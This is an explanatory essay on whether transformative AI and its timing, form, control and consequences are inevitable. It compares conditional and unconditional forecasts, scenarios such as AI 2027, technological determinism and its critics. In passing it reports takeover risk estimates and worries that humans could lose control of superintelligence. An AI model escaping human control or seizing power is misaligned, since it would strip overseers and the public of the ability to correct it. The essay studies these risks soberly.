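# Are the outcomes of transformative AI inevitable? Conditional forecasts and their use in decisions

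## Conditional and unconditional forecasts of transformative AI

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome assuming a stated condition holds. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made one for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They expect superhuman AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". By a superhuman AI researcher they mean, roughly, AI so good at the job that a company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than give up the AI and employ the best human researchers in the world.

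A deliberate slowdown is a decision by governments or companies to develop advanced AI more slowly than they could. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues call for one, ideally starting with an industry-wide pause, so they hope their forecast's assumption of no slowdown turns out false. They are like a doctor who tells a patient what will happen without treatment. But the condition is easily lost, and it is already missing from the post's full title, which ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (an intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI builds better AI).

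An unconditional forecast is a probability with no "if" clause, averaged over everything that might happen first, including whatever decision-makers do. One person can hold both conditional and unconditional forecasts with very different probabilities, and some of the disagreement about whether the future of AI is settled arises because people are quoting different kinds.

### Transformative AI, AGI and superintelligence

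Transformative AI is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and added a more detailed test. AI would very probably qualify if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that brings on such a transition. It would also qualify if it could perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or if a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, drove the transition. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. A chatbot with a billion users would not qualify on that basis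 alone.

The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence describe what an AI can do, while transformative AI describes its effect on society. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, mostly uses AGI to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of fields. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. An AI that is brilliant at a few sciences might transform society even if it is hopeless at most jobs. And an AGI might transform very little for a while if it never leaves the company that built it. The superhuman AI researcher in the opening forecast is also defined by its ability, though a narrow one. Forecasters watch for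 it because a company that had it could use it to work on building everything else.

Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on the target. Sarma and colleagues discuss a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that can do people's work as well as they can, by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median answer was 2116. Both dates are much later than the forecasts of November 2026. Because the answers to two such similar wordings were 69 years apart, it makes sense to clarify what a forecaster is predicting before debating the year.

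### Predictions, projections and scenarios

Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions because future warming depends on human choices about emissions. Meereisportal, a German website about sea ice, defines a prediction as a statement of the form "this will happen" and a projection as one of the form "if X, then Y". The World Bank's climate glossary notes that a projection's assumptions may or may not come true. A projection becomes a forecast or prediction when someone labels it "most likely", according to *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages* from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

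There are many projections in this sense about AI. Cotra (2026) gives one in the subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, which says that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Someone could accept that and still expect no superintelligence for a decade, because Cotra gives no probability that the acceleration will compound. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues is a stronger claim. They considered several extrapolations of this sort and then judged what is likely if nobody slows down on purpose, without forecasting whether anyone will.

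The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) lists several ways the current extrapolation could fail: someone could stop the AI companies, the companies could stop themselves, the estimates could be wrong, or the research could run into a bottleneck. A forecast that assumes no deliberate slowdown excludes only the first two, which are choices. It should still account for the chance of a bottleneck, which is a fact about the world that nobody chooses.

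The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a coherent and consistent set of assumptions, and distinguishes scenarios from predictions and forecasts. Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* reports that OECD economists recently modeled one such scenario, in which an AI-driven market crash combined with higher energy prices could lower global growth by about 0.7 percentage points in 2027, and that the OECD's chief economist said the crash was not a prediction for the coming year. The estimate is useful to a finance ministry even if the crash is very unlikely.

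*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario about AI, was released by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It describes AI agents automating AI research and reaching superintelligence by early 2028, and it includes specific dates and many geopolitical events. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the host suggested that many of the very concrete details are probably unlikely, since however the world turns out, it will contain many unlikely concrete things. Lifland agreed. If a story has twenty independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all twenty come true is about 1%. A reader who checks every detail will therefore almost certainly find some that are wrong, even if the general course of events is right.

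An earlier scenario by the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 described the next five years of AI, held up well overall but got some details wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judges it favorably but lists several misses: the United States limited chip exports to China in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than predicted, and an expected rise in AI propaganda did not happen.

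But Lifland also told the interviewer that on the most important points the team tried to write down what they thought most likely. Under the IPCC's rule, those parts of *AI 2027* are a forecast, and readers can easily take the rest as a forecast too. Zvi worried in November 2026 that some people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it was only a possibility.

### Five things that may be called inevitable

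"Inevitable" is ambiguous in this debate because people apply it to at least five things: whether transformative AI arrives, when it arrives, what form it takes, who controls it, and what follows. The opposite of an inevitable outcome is a contingent one, which could still turn out differently depending on future events or choices.

The claim that transformative AI will eventually arrive is the easiest of these to believe, partly because it sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. Even so, Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that current trends in investment and improvement will persist. They list a technical plateau, tight credit, public backlash and regulation among the things that could cause an "AI winter", a long period of stagnation. The date of arrival depends more on such conditions than eventual arrival does. Zvi observes that collective action by companies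 or governments would lengthen timelines, which could happen even if arrival were certain in the end.

Karnofsky's definition deliberately leaves open what form transformative AI takes. A few systems that speed up science would count, and so would a general replacement for office workers, though living with one would be very different from living with the other. Who controls the AI depends on other events. In *AI 2027*, the US government turns the AI companies into something like defence contractors, while China steals the weights of the leading American AI (the learned numbers that make up a model). Transformative AI could be developed without either event happening. It is also possible that no human ends up in control.

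The effects of an AI capability may depend on how fast it spreads. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workplaces, and when society measurably changes. After American factories began adopting electricity, productivity took two to four decades to rise across the sector. The lag may well be shorter for AI (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), but it depends partly on how firms and governments use the technology.

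These beliefs can come in almost any combination. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects AI capabilities to advance much faster within a year or two. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but thinks the risk would stay exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Someone could go further and think that arrival is nearly certain but what follows is wide open. Zvi leans the other way. He thinks people could still stop the companies, so the date is open, but that superintelligence built this quickly would probably kill everyone. Whether these two would call the outcome inevitable depends on which of the five they take the question to be about.

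### How two forecasts make one number

The link between conditional and unconditional forecasts is a piece of elementary probability. Write O for the outcome and let A stand for each of the things that might happen first. The possible A's must not overlap and must between them cover every case. Then:

P(O) = Σ P(O given A) × P(A)

In words: take the probability of the outcome in each case, multiply it by the probability of that case, and add up the results.

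Suppose a forecaster thinks that transformative AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2028 if there is no deliberate slowdown, and a 10% chance if there is one. The same forecaster gives a slowdown a 30% chance. The unconditional forecast is therefore (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.45, or 45%.

The 45% forecast is correct as an average of two cases, weighted by how likely each is. Once it is known whether governments and companies slow down, the forecaster should change it to 10% if they do or 60% if they don't.

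The average also throws information away, which shows up when the inputs change:

| Chance of arrival without a slowdown | Chance of arrival with a slowdown | Chance of a slowdown | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 45% |
| 48% | 38% | 30% | 45% |
| 60% | 10% | 60% | 30% |

The top two rows have the same unconditional forecast, but one forecaster sees a large difference between a future with a slowdown and a future without one, while the other sees little difference. The forecaster in the bottom row has the same beliefs about the technology as the one in the top row. The forecast has dropped by 15 points only because a slowdown has become more likely, and a newspaper that reported just the drop could easily lead readers to think that AI research had stalled.

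Confusing conditional and unconditional forecasts can also create or exaggerate a disagreement. Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and presents this as a difference with the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters call it likely. The difference may be real, but their forecast assumes no slowdown and Zvi's has no such condition. Someone who gave a 55% chance without a slowdown, 10% with one, and a 20% chance of a slowdown would arrive at 46% overall and could agree with both forecasts.

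Forecasts matter to a government or a company to the degree that they could change which action is best, a property called decision relevance. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because an official who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given course of action would change that chance. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions instead, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies. On that view, the 60% and 10% forecasts are the useful ones, at least for anyone who can influence whether a slowdown happens.

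Most people have no say in whether AI development slows down. A city deciding how many teachers to train has to plan around whatever the AI companies and the great powers do, so a single figure like the 45% is attractive. To use the two conditional forecasts instead, the city would also need an estimate of the chance of a slowdown. That is a forecast about politics, and AI experts may be no better at making it than anyone else.

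## The view that the course of AI is largely fixed

Technological determinism is the view that technologies arrive in roughly a set order and shape society largely regardless of what people choose. People believe this about AI for two different reasons. Some think that choices make little difference in the long run, because a slowdown only postpones the result. Others think that a slowdown could make a large difference but that nobody will choose one, because whoever holds back loses to whoever doesn't. A treaty to slow AI that the United States and China both kept would refute the second view but not the first.

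### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the startup Mechanize, gave the boldest recent statement of the view in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that to a first approximation "the future course of civilization has already been fixed" by physical constraints and economic incentives. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain choosing a destination, as people like to imagine. They think people who put barriers in the stream's way only delay its arrival at the bottom.

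Barnett and colleagues first argue that inventions have to wait for their prerequisites. Nobody could have built a telescope before someone learned to grind lenses, or electric lights before someone learned to generate electricity. Once the prerequisites are in place, several people often make the same invention independently. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, about two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

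Cases like these are decent evidence that if one inventor had given up, another would soon have succeeded. They are much weaker evidence about who ends up in control. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Bell got the patent, but the world would have had telephones even if Gray had won it.

Barnett and colleagues also draw evidence from civilisations that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec society had developed separately from his own for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids around central plazas, currency, the concept of zero, hereditary nobles, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and compare this with evolution, which produced very similar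 eyes in octopuses and vertebrates.

The two societies did resemble each other, but the Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs had none of these. Cortés took the Aztec capital within about two years, and local allies and smallpox contributed a great deal to his victory. Two societies can converge over ten thousand years and one can still be centuries ahead of the other when they meet. That gap may matter more to the people alive at the time than the convergence does.

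The last part of the argument is that incentives favor full automation. A company can give a cleaner a better vacuum, but the cleaner still has to be in the room. If it builds a robot that cleans the room alone, it can build a thousand of them and clean a thousand rooms with no workers. Barnett and colleagues think the same is true of virtually every job. They expect AI to assist workers for a while because its abilities are limited, but they think AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that helps them in the long run, and that any nation that declines to use it will fall far behind. They therefore call the choice between building helpful tools and automating whole jobs a false one.

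The view that the course of AI is largely fixed goes well beyond what the history of invention supports. Two people independently invented the jet engine at about the same time, but we can't infer from this how many jobs a society will hand over to machines. A machine may be able to do a judge's work long before any country lets it, and a country that kept human judges might not fall behind by much.

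### Technologies that people did restrict

Americans nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country allows a human cloning industry. Barnett and colleagues respond differently to these two apparent counterexamples. They argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job nearly as cheaply. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, since nothing else comes close to their power, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread.

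They accept that human cloning looks like a counterexample. But cloning would take decades or even centuries to give a country a meaningful advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation, so they think we can learn little from the restraint so far. They also list controls that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, and gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet.

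The rule they end with is narrower than the one they started with. They say that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages to its adopters, though delay or regulation may be possible. That is a reasonable hypothesis, and a single clear case of a society permanently refusing such a technology would count against it. But someone could explain away any refusal afterwards by saying that the advantage was too small or too slow. Applying the rule to AI also requires knowing in advance that full automation has no good substitute. AI that assists workers is an obvious possible substitute, and the argument that it can't compete depends on the comparison with the cleaning robots.

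### Why the founders want to go faster

Barnett and colleagues treat the arrival of transformative AI as inevitable, along with its form, full automation. These are two of the five things that people may call inevitable. They leave the date partly open, since they say the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it. Barnett and colleagues barely discuss who will control the AI.

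The founders advise accelerating full automation, but this doesn't follow from its inevitability. Someone who thought full automation was certain and terrible would want to delay it as long as possible. The advice depends on a separate claim that full automation will be good, which the founders argue for much less. They say it would create vast wealth, lead to cures that extend billions of lives, and perhaps end chronic pain.

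The founders also have a commercial interest in people believing them. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports Besiroglu's announcement that Mechanize was aiming for the "full automation of all work". *Startup Seeks To Replace All Human Labor With AI* (Gánem, 2025) describes its planned products as simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI. The founders' essay warns companies that they will struggle if they ignore the coming automation, and ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. This commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the examples carefully and perhaps to consider which ones the founders left out.

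### If one abstains, another proceeds

"If we don't build it, someone else will" is probably the most common argument for thinking AI is unstoppable. It doesn't depend on a theory about the order of inventions, but it does require an explanation of why others can't be persuaded not to build it. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked on this question as an academic studying technological determinism and gave his answer in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Critics of determinism used to say that technology merely opens a door, and Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through".

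The mechanism resembles natural selection. Most groups are free to ignore a new technology until one group adopts it and becomes richer or better armed. The others must then adopt it too or lose resources to that group. Eventually nearly every remaining group uses the technology, even if nobody wanted everyone to use it. Farming may have spread this way. Dafoe points to evidence that the health and welfare of the typical person fell for much of the time between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. If so, a technology can be very hard to avoid and still be bad for most people for thousands of years, so the fact that a technology is inevitable doesn't mean we should be glad of it.

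Competition can work this way without constant wars because people anticipate them. Governments modernise before an enemy forces them to, just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of waiting for the plane to crash. Dafoe thinks this is why scholars who study individual decisions tend to see free choice, while those who study whole centuries tend to see a pattern that nobody controlled.

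Dafoe's main example is Japan. As he tells it, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan largely avoided contact with the outside world for roughly 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade, and said he would come back with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, Japan's new rulers set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

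Japan's refusal ended, as a determinist would expect, but only after two centuries. It lasted that long partly because Japan is an island and hard to invade, and it ended because a rival had kept developing the technology that Japan gave up. If every power had given up steamships and cannon, nobody could have forced Japan to change course. The competition argument is therefore a conditional forecast that a technology will spread if at least one capable rival remains free to adopt it and gains by doing so.

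Research on how countries adopt technology provides some support for the mechanism. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition among states makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption, because they want to avoid foreign attack or coercion. Most states rely on technology invented abroad, so this argument mainly concerns when countries adopt existing inventions.

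Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applied the argument to AI in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". He wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable. He argued that even if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because AI is so valuable and nobody has a way to enforce a halt.

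In this version, AI will inevitably arrive, and every major power that wants to remain one will inevitably adopt it. The form AI takes and what its consequences will be are left open. A country or company that can't bind its rivals is advised to adapt and keep up, as Japan eventually did. But the argument assumes that whoever builds the AI benefits from it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), argues that advanced AI will endanger its owners far more than nuclear weapons endanger theirs, because they may lose control of it. If he is right, a country could win the race and be worse off for it, and the pressure to race would last only until governments recognised this danger.

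### Determinists who leave room for choice

Dafoe thinks some efforts to change the course of AI are still worthwhile, and that people should look for changes that will last and avoid those the system would cancel out. For example, safety researchers helped develop a technique that trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, but it was so useful commercially that he suggests companies might have developed it about two years later anyway. He would rather people work on safety problems that the market won't solve in time, much as someone could have invented the seatbelt before the car. He is more doubtful about steering technology onto a different path, because that requires finding two workable paths and foreseeing where each leads.

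In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei calls progress in the underlying technology inexorable, but he thinks people can and should shape the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and the way they introduce AI to society. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he writes. Barnett and colleagues also treat AI's arrival as settled, but their position conflicts with Amodei's because they expect roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

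Keller, one of the sharper critics of the Mechanize essay, is also a determinist. In *Water Above the Ocean*, Keller argues that the way a society produces things largely predicts what kind of society it becomes. Rice farmers need shared irrigation, while wheat farmers mostly don't. Societies that farmed with ploughs, which reward physical strength, became more patriarchal than those that used hoes. Keller sees this as a reason to worry about AI. A government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to treat them well, so citizens would have to rely on their rulers' kindness.

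Keller also extends the stream metaphor, pointing out that not all water is in the ocean. Some is in mountain lakes, and some has been frozen in glaciers for over a million years. Thailand still has a king whom it is illegal to insult, and the Amish still live without much modern technology. These examples show that a small group can resist a wider trend, though the Amish may manage this only because they threaten nobody and live inside a powerful country that protects them.

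Keller's comparison with the British Empire is better. Keller thinks Britain was always going to lose its colonies because they cost too much to run from so far away. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India the end of British rule displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Someone who was certain in 1900 that the empire would end would still have had good reason to care how it ended.

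On this view, a highly automated future is coming, but its date, who controls it and how it affects people are still open. Keller advises shaping the transition, preferably under liberal democracies that pass laws against the worst risks, such as engineered plagues. Keller doesn't want the United States to stop AI on its own and would like some technologies, such as self-driving cars, to arrive sooner. Keller criticizes Barnett and colleagues for treating speed as if it weren't a decision. Going faster leaves society less time to prepare, so Keller thinks anyone who recommends it should argue that the extra risk is worth taking.

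### Delay without prevention

A still weaker version of the original claim is that people can delay superintelligence but can't prevent it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look*, the message is that people can't stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

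Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, gives several reasons why the delay couldn't last forever. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. The planners expect inspectors to find about 98.5% of the world's AI chips, but a country that hid the other 1.5% might reach an intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade. Training also gets cheaper every year, and once a computer of the size a university might own is enough to train a dangerous AI, no inspector could realistically find every project. The blogger adds that a long delay would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

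These are good reasons to expect a slowdown to become harder to maintain, but they don't show that prevention is impossible. Astral Codex Ten suggests that halting the fall in training costs could require authoritarian-seeming measures or slower economic growth. So "can't prevent" here is closer to "can't prevent in a way people would accept", and what people will accept may change if AI frightens them enough. The plan is also less deterministic than the summary in Axios. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers can't solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend.

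Delay only helps if people use it, so the advice is to spend the extra years on alignment and on spreading control of AI among more companies and countries. On this view, transformative AI is still likely to arrive, but when it arrives, who controls it and what follows would all depend on whether the deal happens. The scenario puts the chance of this plan or something like it at 5–20%. Amodei objected in January that nobody could enforce a halt, and the inspections are meant to make one enforceable, at least for a decade or two.

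## The view that the outcome depends on choices still to be made

Even an enforceable slowdown would happen only if governments chose it, and nobody knows whether they will. People who think the course of AI is open argue from uncertainties like this one. They say that "inevitable" is a much stronger claim than "likely", that trends in AI depend partly on decisions, and that a few people make the most important ones.

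### Likely outcomes and guaranteed ones

An outcome is guaranteed only if it happens on every plausible path, not just the most likely one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that the AI companies race ahead, a 30% chance that a treaty holds them back, and a 30% chance that investors lose patience and stop funding them. If superintelligence arrives by 2030 in the first case but not in the other two, it happens in the most likely future but has only a 40% chance of happening.

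An outcome can also be guaranteed when nobody knows the path to it. A marble dropped into a bowl will end up at the bottom, even though you can't predict its route. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a chapter of a study from Leiden University, frames the question about history as whether all or most of the possible paths converge on the same place. Barnett and colleagues think they do, as their image of the stream implies. To refute them, a critic has to show that some of history's surprises change the outcome, not just that history is full of surprises.

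Convergence is a matter of degree. Ben-Menahem (1997), in *Historical contingency*, proposes that an event is more contingent the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, also defines necessity by causal sensitivity and concludes that necessity is always relative. On this approach, anyone who calls an outcome inevitable should say which changes it would survive. The telephone would still have been invented if Alexander Graham Bell had fallen ill in 1876, but perhaps not if a war had closed every laboratory in Europe and America. Superintelligence might easily still arrive if one AI company went bankrupt, but it might be delayed for decades if the United States and China both restricted chips. I suspect much of the disagreement arises because determinists have small changes like the bankruptcy in mind, while their critics are thinking of large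 ones like the chip restrictions.

This argument's weakness is that hardly anything happens on every path, and a planner can safely treat a 97% chance as a certainty. Barnett and colleagues say only that the future is fixed "to a first approximation". They could also reply that a treaty between rivals isn't a plausible path. The argument shows that they need to defend that claim, but doesn't show that it is false.

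### Trends and the decisions behind them

Most forecasts of transformative AI start from a trend, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought that people who believe in historical inevitability mistake trends for laws. The encyclopedia article *Determinism in History* explains that, in his view, a law is conditional and allows a prediction whenever certain conditions hold, whereas a trend is just a fact about what has happened so far. In a passage that the blog Farnam Street quotes, Popper accepts that trends can have explanations, but says they persist only while certain initial conditions do. He describes people who forget this as believing in "absolute trends".

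The trend in AI depends on the supply of chips and electricity, which is partly set by physical limits, and on what companies choose to do with them. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI startup Workshop Labs, argues that choices also started the boom. In *Technocalvinism*, he points out that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with a billion-dollar donation from people who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT although most people at the company didn't expect it to succeed. Drago thinks decisions like these brought general AI decades closer. That is hard to check, since another company might have made the same decisions a few years later.

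A trend can consist entirely of people's decisions and still be hard to change. Every customer is free not to buy an umbrella, but a shop can count on selling more of them when it rains. Similarly, if competition pushes every AI company to spend more on chips, the trend may be very reliable. Popper's point therefore matters most where the people deciding have a strong reason to decide differently. Fear of losing control of AI might be such a reason, and so might a law.

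### When only a few people decide

One director changing their mind can matter in AI, whereas it would make almost no difference in an industry with thousands of similar firms. Drago says a couple of companies are on course to control the main computing clusters and the best models, and that very few people can advance the research. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and then had to add another half a billion.

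But having few competitors doesn't make restraint likely if each expects the others to carry on. If only three companies could build superintelligence and each had an independent 10% chance of stopping, the chance that all three would stop would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If a law requiring all three to stop had a 10% chance of passing, that chance would be one in ten, a hundred times higher.

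The concentration of AI development matters mainly because three companies can make a deal with each other and a government can monitor them, neither of which would be feasible with three thousand. The argument from concentration will therefore weaken as cheaper training lets more companies and countries build dangerous AI.

### The lazy argument

If an outcome is already fixed, trying to change it can seem pointless. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the lazy argument, or idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. In *De Fato* ("On Fate"), Cicero gives the example of a sick man who is fated either to recover or not to recover. By this reasoning, whichever is fated will happen whether or not he calls a doctor, so there is no point in calling one.

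The Stoic Chrysippus believed that everything is fated but still rejected the argument. He said fate can include an outcome together with the actions that bring it about. If Laius is fated to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Nor, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, does it follow that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, the sick man may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because he called.

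The mistake is in the words "whether or not". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* points out that even if earlier causes guarantee a patient's recovery, it can still be true that the patient would die without treatment. Likewise, a forecast that AI will probably go well might be correct only because thousands of people will work hard on making it safe. They would misunderstand the forecast if they all took it as a reason to stop.

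Chrysippus thought that some outcomes happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a poor example, because the day depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that Socrates will die eventually. People make the same mistake about AI when they treat its eventual arrival as if the date were fixed.

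Another ancient philosopher, Carneades, thought Chrysippus's reply didn't go far enough. If earlier causes settle everything, they also settle whether the man calls the doctor, and then it is hard to see how anything is in his power. Carneades argued that since some things clearly are in our power, not everything can be fated. Philosophers still disagree about this, but a government can decide what to do about AI without resolving the disagreement. It needs to know whether the outcome would differ if it acted differently, and both Chrysippus and Carneades allow that it might.

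### Determinism, predictability and powerlessness

Philosophers usually define determinism as the claim that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes it from predictability and from fatalism, the view that events will happen no matter what we do. Unlike fatalism, determinism and predictability don't necessarily make people powerless.

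The weather could follow exact laws and still be unpredictable a month ahead, because tiny differences in the air today grow into large ones. Drivers predictably stop at red lights, although they could drive on. Someone holding a lottery ticket can neither predict the draw nor influence it.

Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies "regardless of what choices we make now", which is a claim that people are powerless to change the outcome. Neither physics nor confident predictions can establish this. Even if the laws of nature fix the future, they may do so through people's choices. And an expert who is 95% sure that the United States and China won't agree to slow down could still believe that an agreement would work.

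An outcome can be uncertain even when nobody can do much about it. For example, a forecaster might be unsure whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030 only because the research could run into a technical bottleneck. People who reject inevitability can go wrong by concluding that the outcome of AI is up to us just because it is uncertain.

Drago comes close to repeating the lazy argument. He notes that Karl Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to bring it about, and that Mechanize calls full automation inevitable while trying to hire engineers. He thinks people who truly believed their cause was inevitable wouldn't need to do anything. Chrysippus could have answered that the revolution might be certain partly because someone would write the pamphlet. Mechanize can answer more simply that it wants automation to come sooner.

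### Replies to the Mechanize essay

Ilija Lichkovski criticised the essay for overlooking how unevenly influence over history is distributed. He thinks a few people at a few moments can matter more than everyone else put together. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and didn't report an attack. Lichkovski believes that if Petrov had followed the rules, a nuclear war would probably have ended advanced civilisation. With enough moments like this, possible histories should spread further apart over time instead of converging.

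Lichkovski's colleague senyakk replied with a defence of determinism in *human agency at stake*. senyakk accepts that accidents determine how long societies stay on different paths, but thinks that better technologies win in the end. For example, Cornelis Drebbel built a steerable submarine in 1620, but almost two centuries passed before anyone used one in combat. Movable type suited Chinese badly because the script has thousands of characters, but computers now handle all of them easily. On this view, one country may fall behind while another gets lucky, but these local accidents average out, and after a few centuries the difference is hard to see.

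Accidents average out if they are small, independent and reversible. A nuclear war is not reversible, and a lucky invention somewhere else wouldn't make up for it. senyakk seems to agree, since the essay calls automation inevitable "unless" a catastrophe destroys humanity or sends it back to the Stone Age. Petrov may have prevented such a catastrophe. So whether the averaging argument works for AI depends on whether something irreversible could happen, such as people losing control of a superintelligence or a small group using one to seize power permanently. If it could, a single decision might have permanent effects, even if every country would eventually have invented the same machines.

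senyakk doesn't think that everything about AI is settled anyway. The essay treats automation as inevitable but leaves open who owns it and who benefits, and it calls for society as a whole to take control of the technology.

Drago disputes a different part of the case, the claim that technologies arrive in a set order. He argues that a society can choose what to work on first among the things it is already able to invent, though he agrees that nobody could have built the internet before the Industrial Revolution. "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields," he writes, and he sees no reason why software for attacking computers has to come before software for defending them. Researchers call choosing the order in this way differential technological development. Drago's historical examples include the Apollo programme and the subsidies that supported renewable energy until it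 could compete with coal.

For AI, he wants companies to build tools that make workers more productive before others build AI that replaces them. He expects people to pay a lot for anything that keeps them employed. These customers would also greatly outnumber the businesses buying full automation, so the toolmakers could learn from more customers and improve faster. But this has to happen before too many people lose their jobs and can't afford the tools.

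This is a good reply to the claim that the order of inventions is fixed. It is less convincing as a way of avoiding full automation, because people who build a tool to help accountants may later learn from it how to replace accountants. Drago admits that he can't guarantee success. He also has a commercial interest, since Workshop Labs is developing one of the technologies he recommends, AI that serves individual people.

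### Attempts to slow AI in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and criticised "lazy" thinking in the industry that treats it as inevitable and asks only how to build it safely, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. Wang thought a good future would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". In a second post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he added that "this path is not inevitable".

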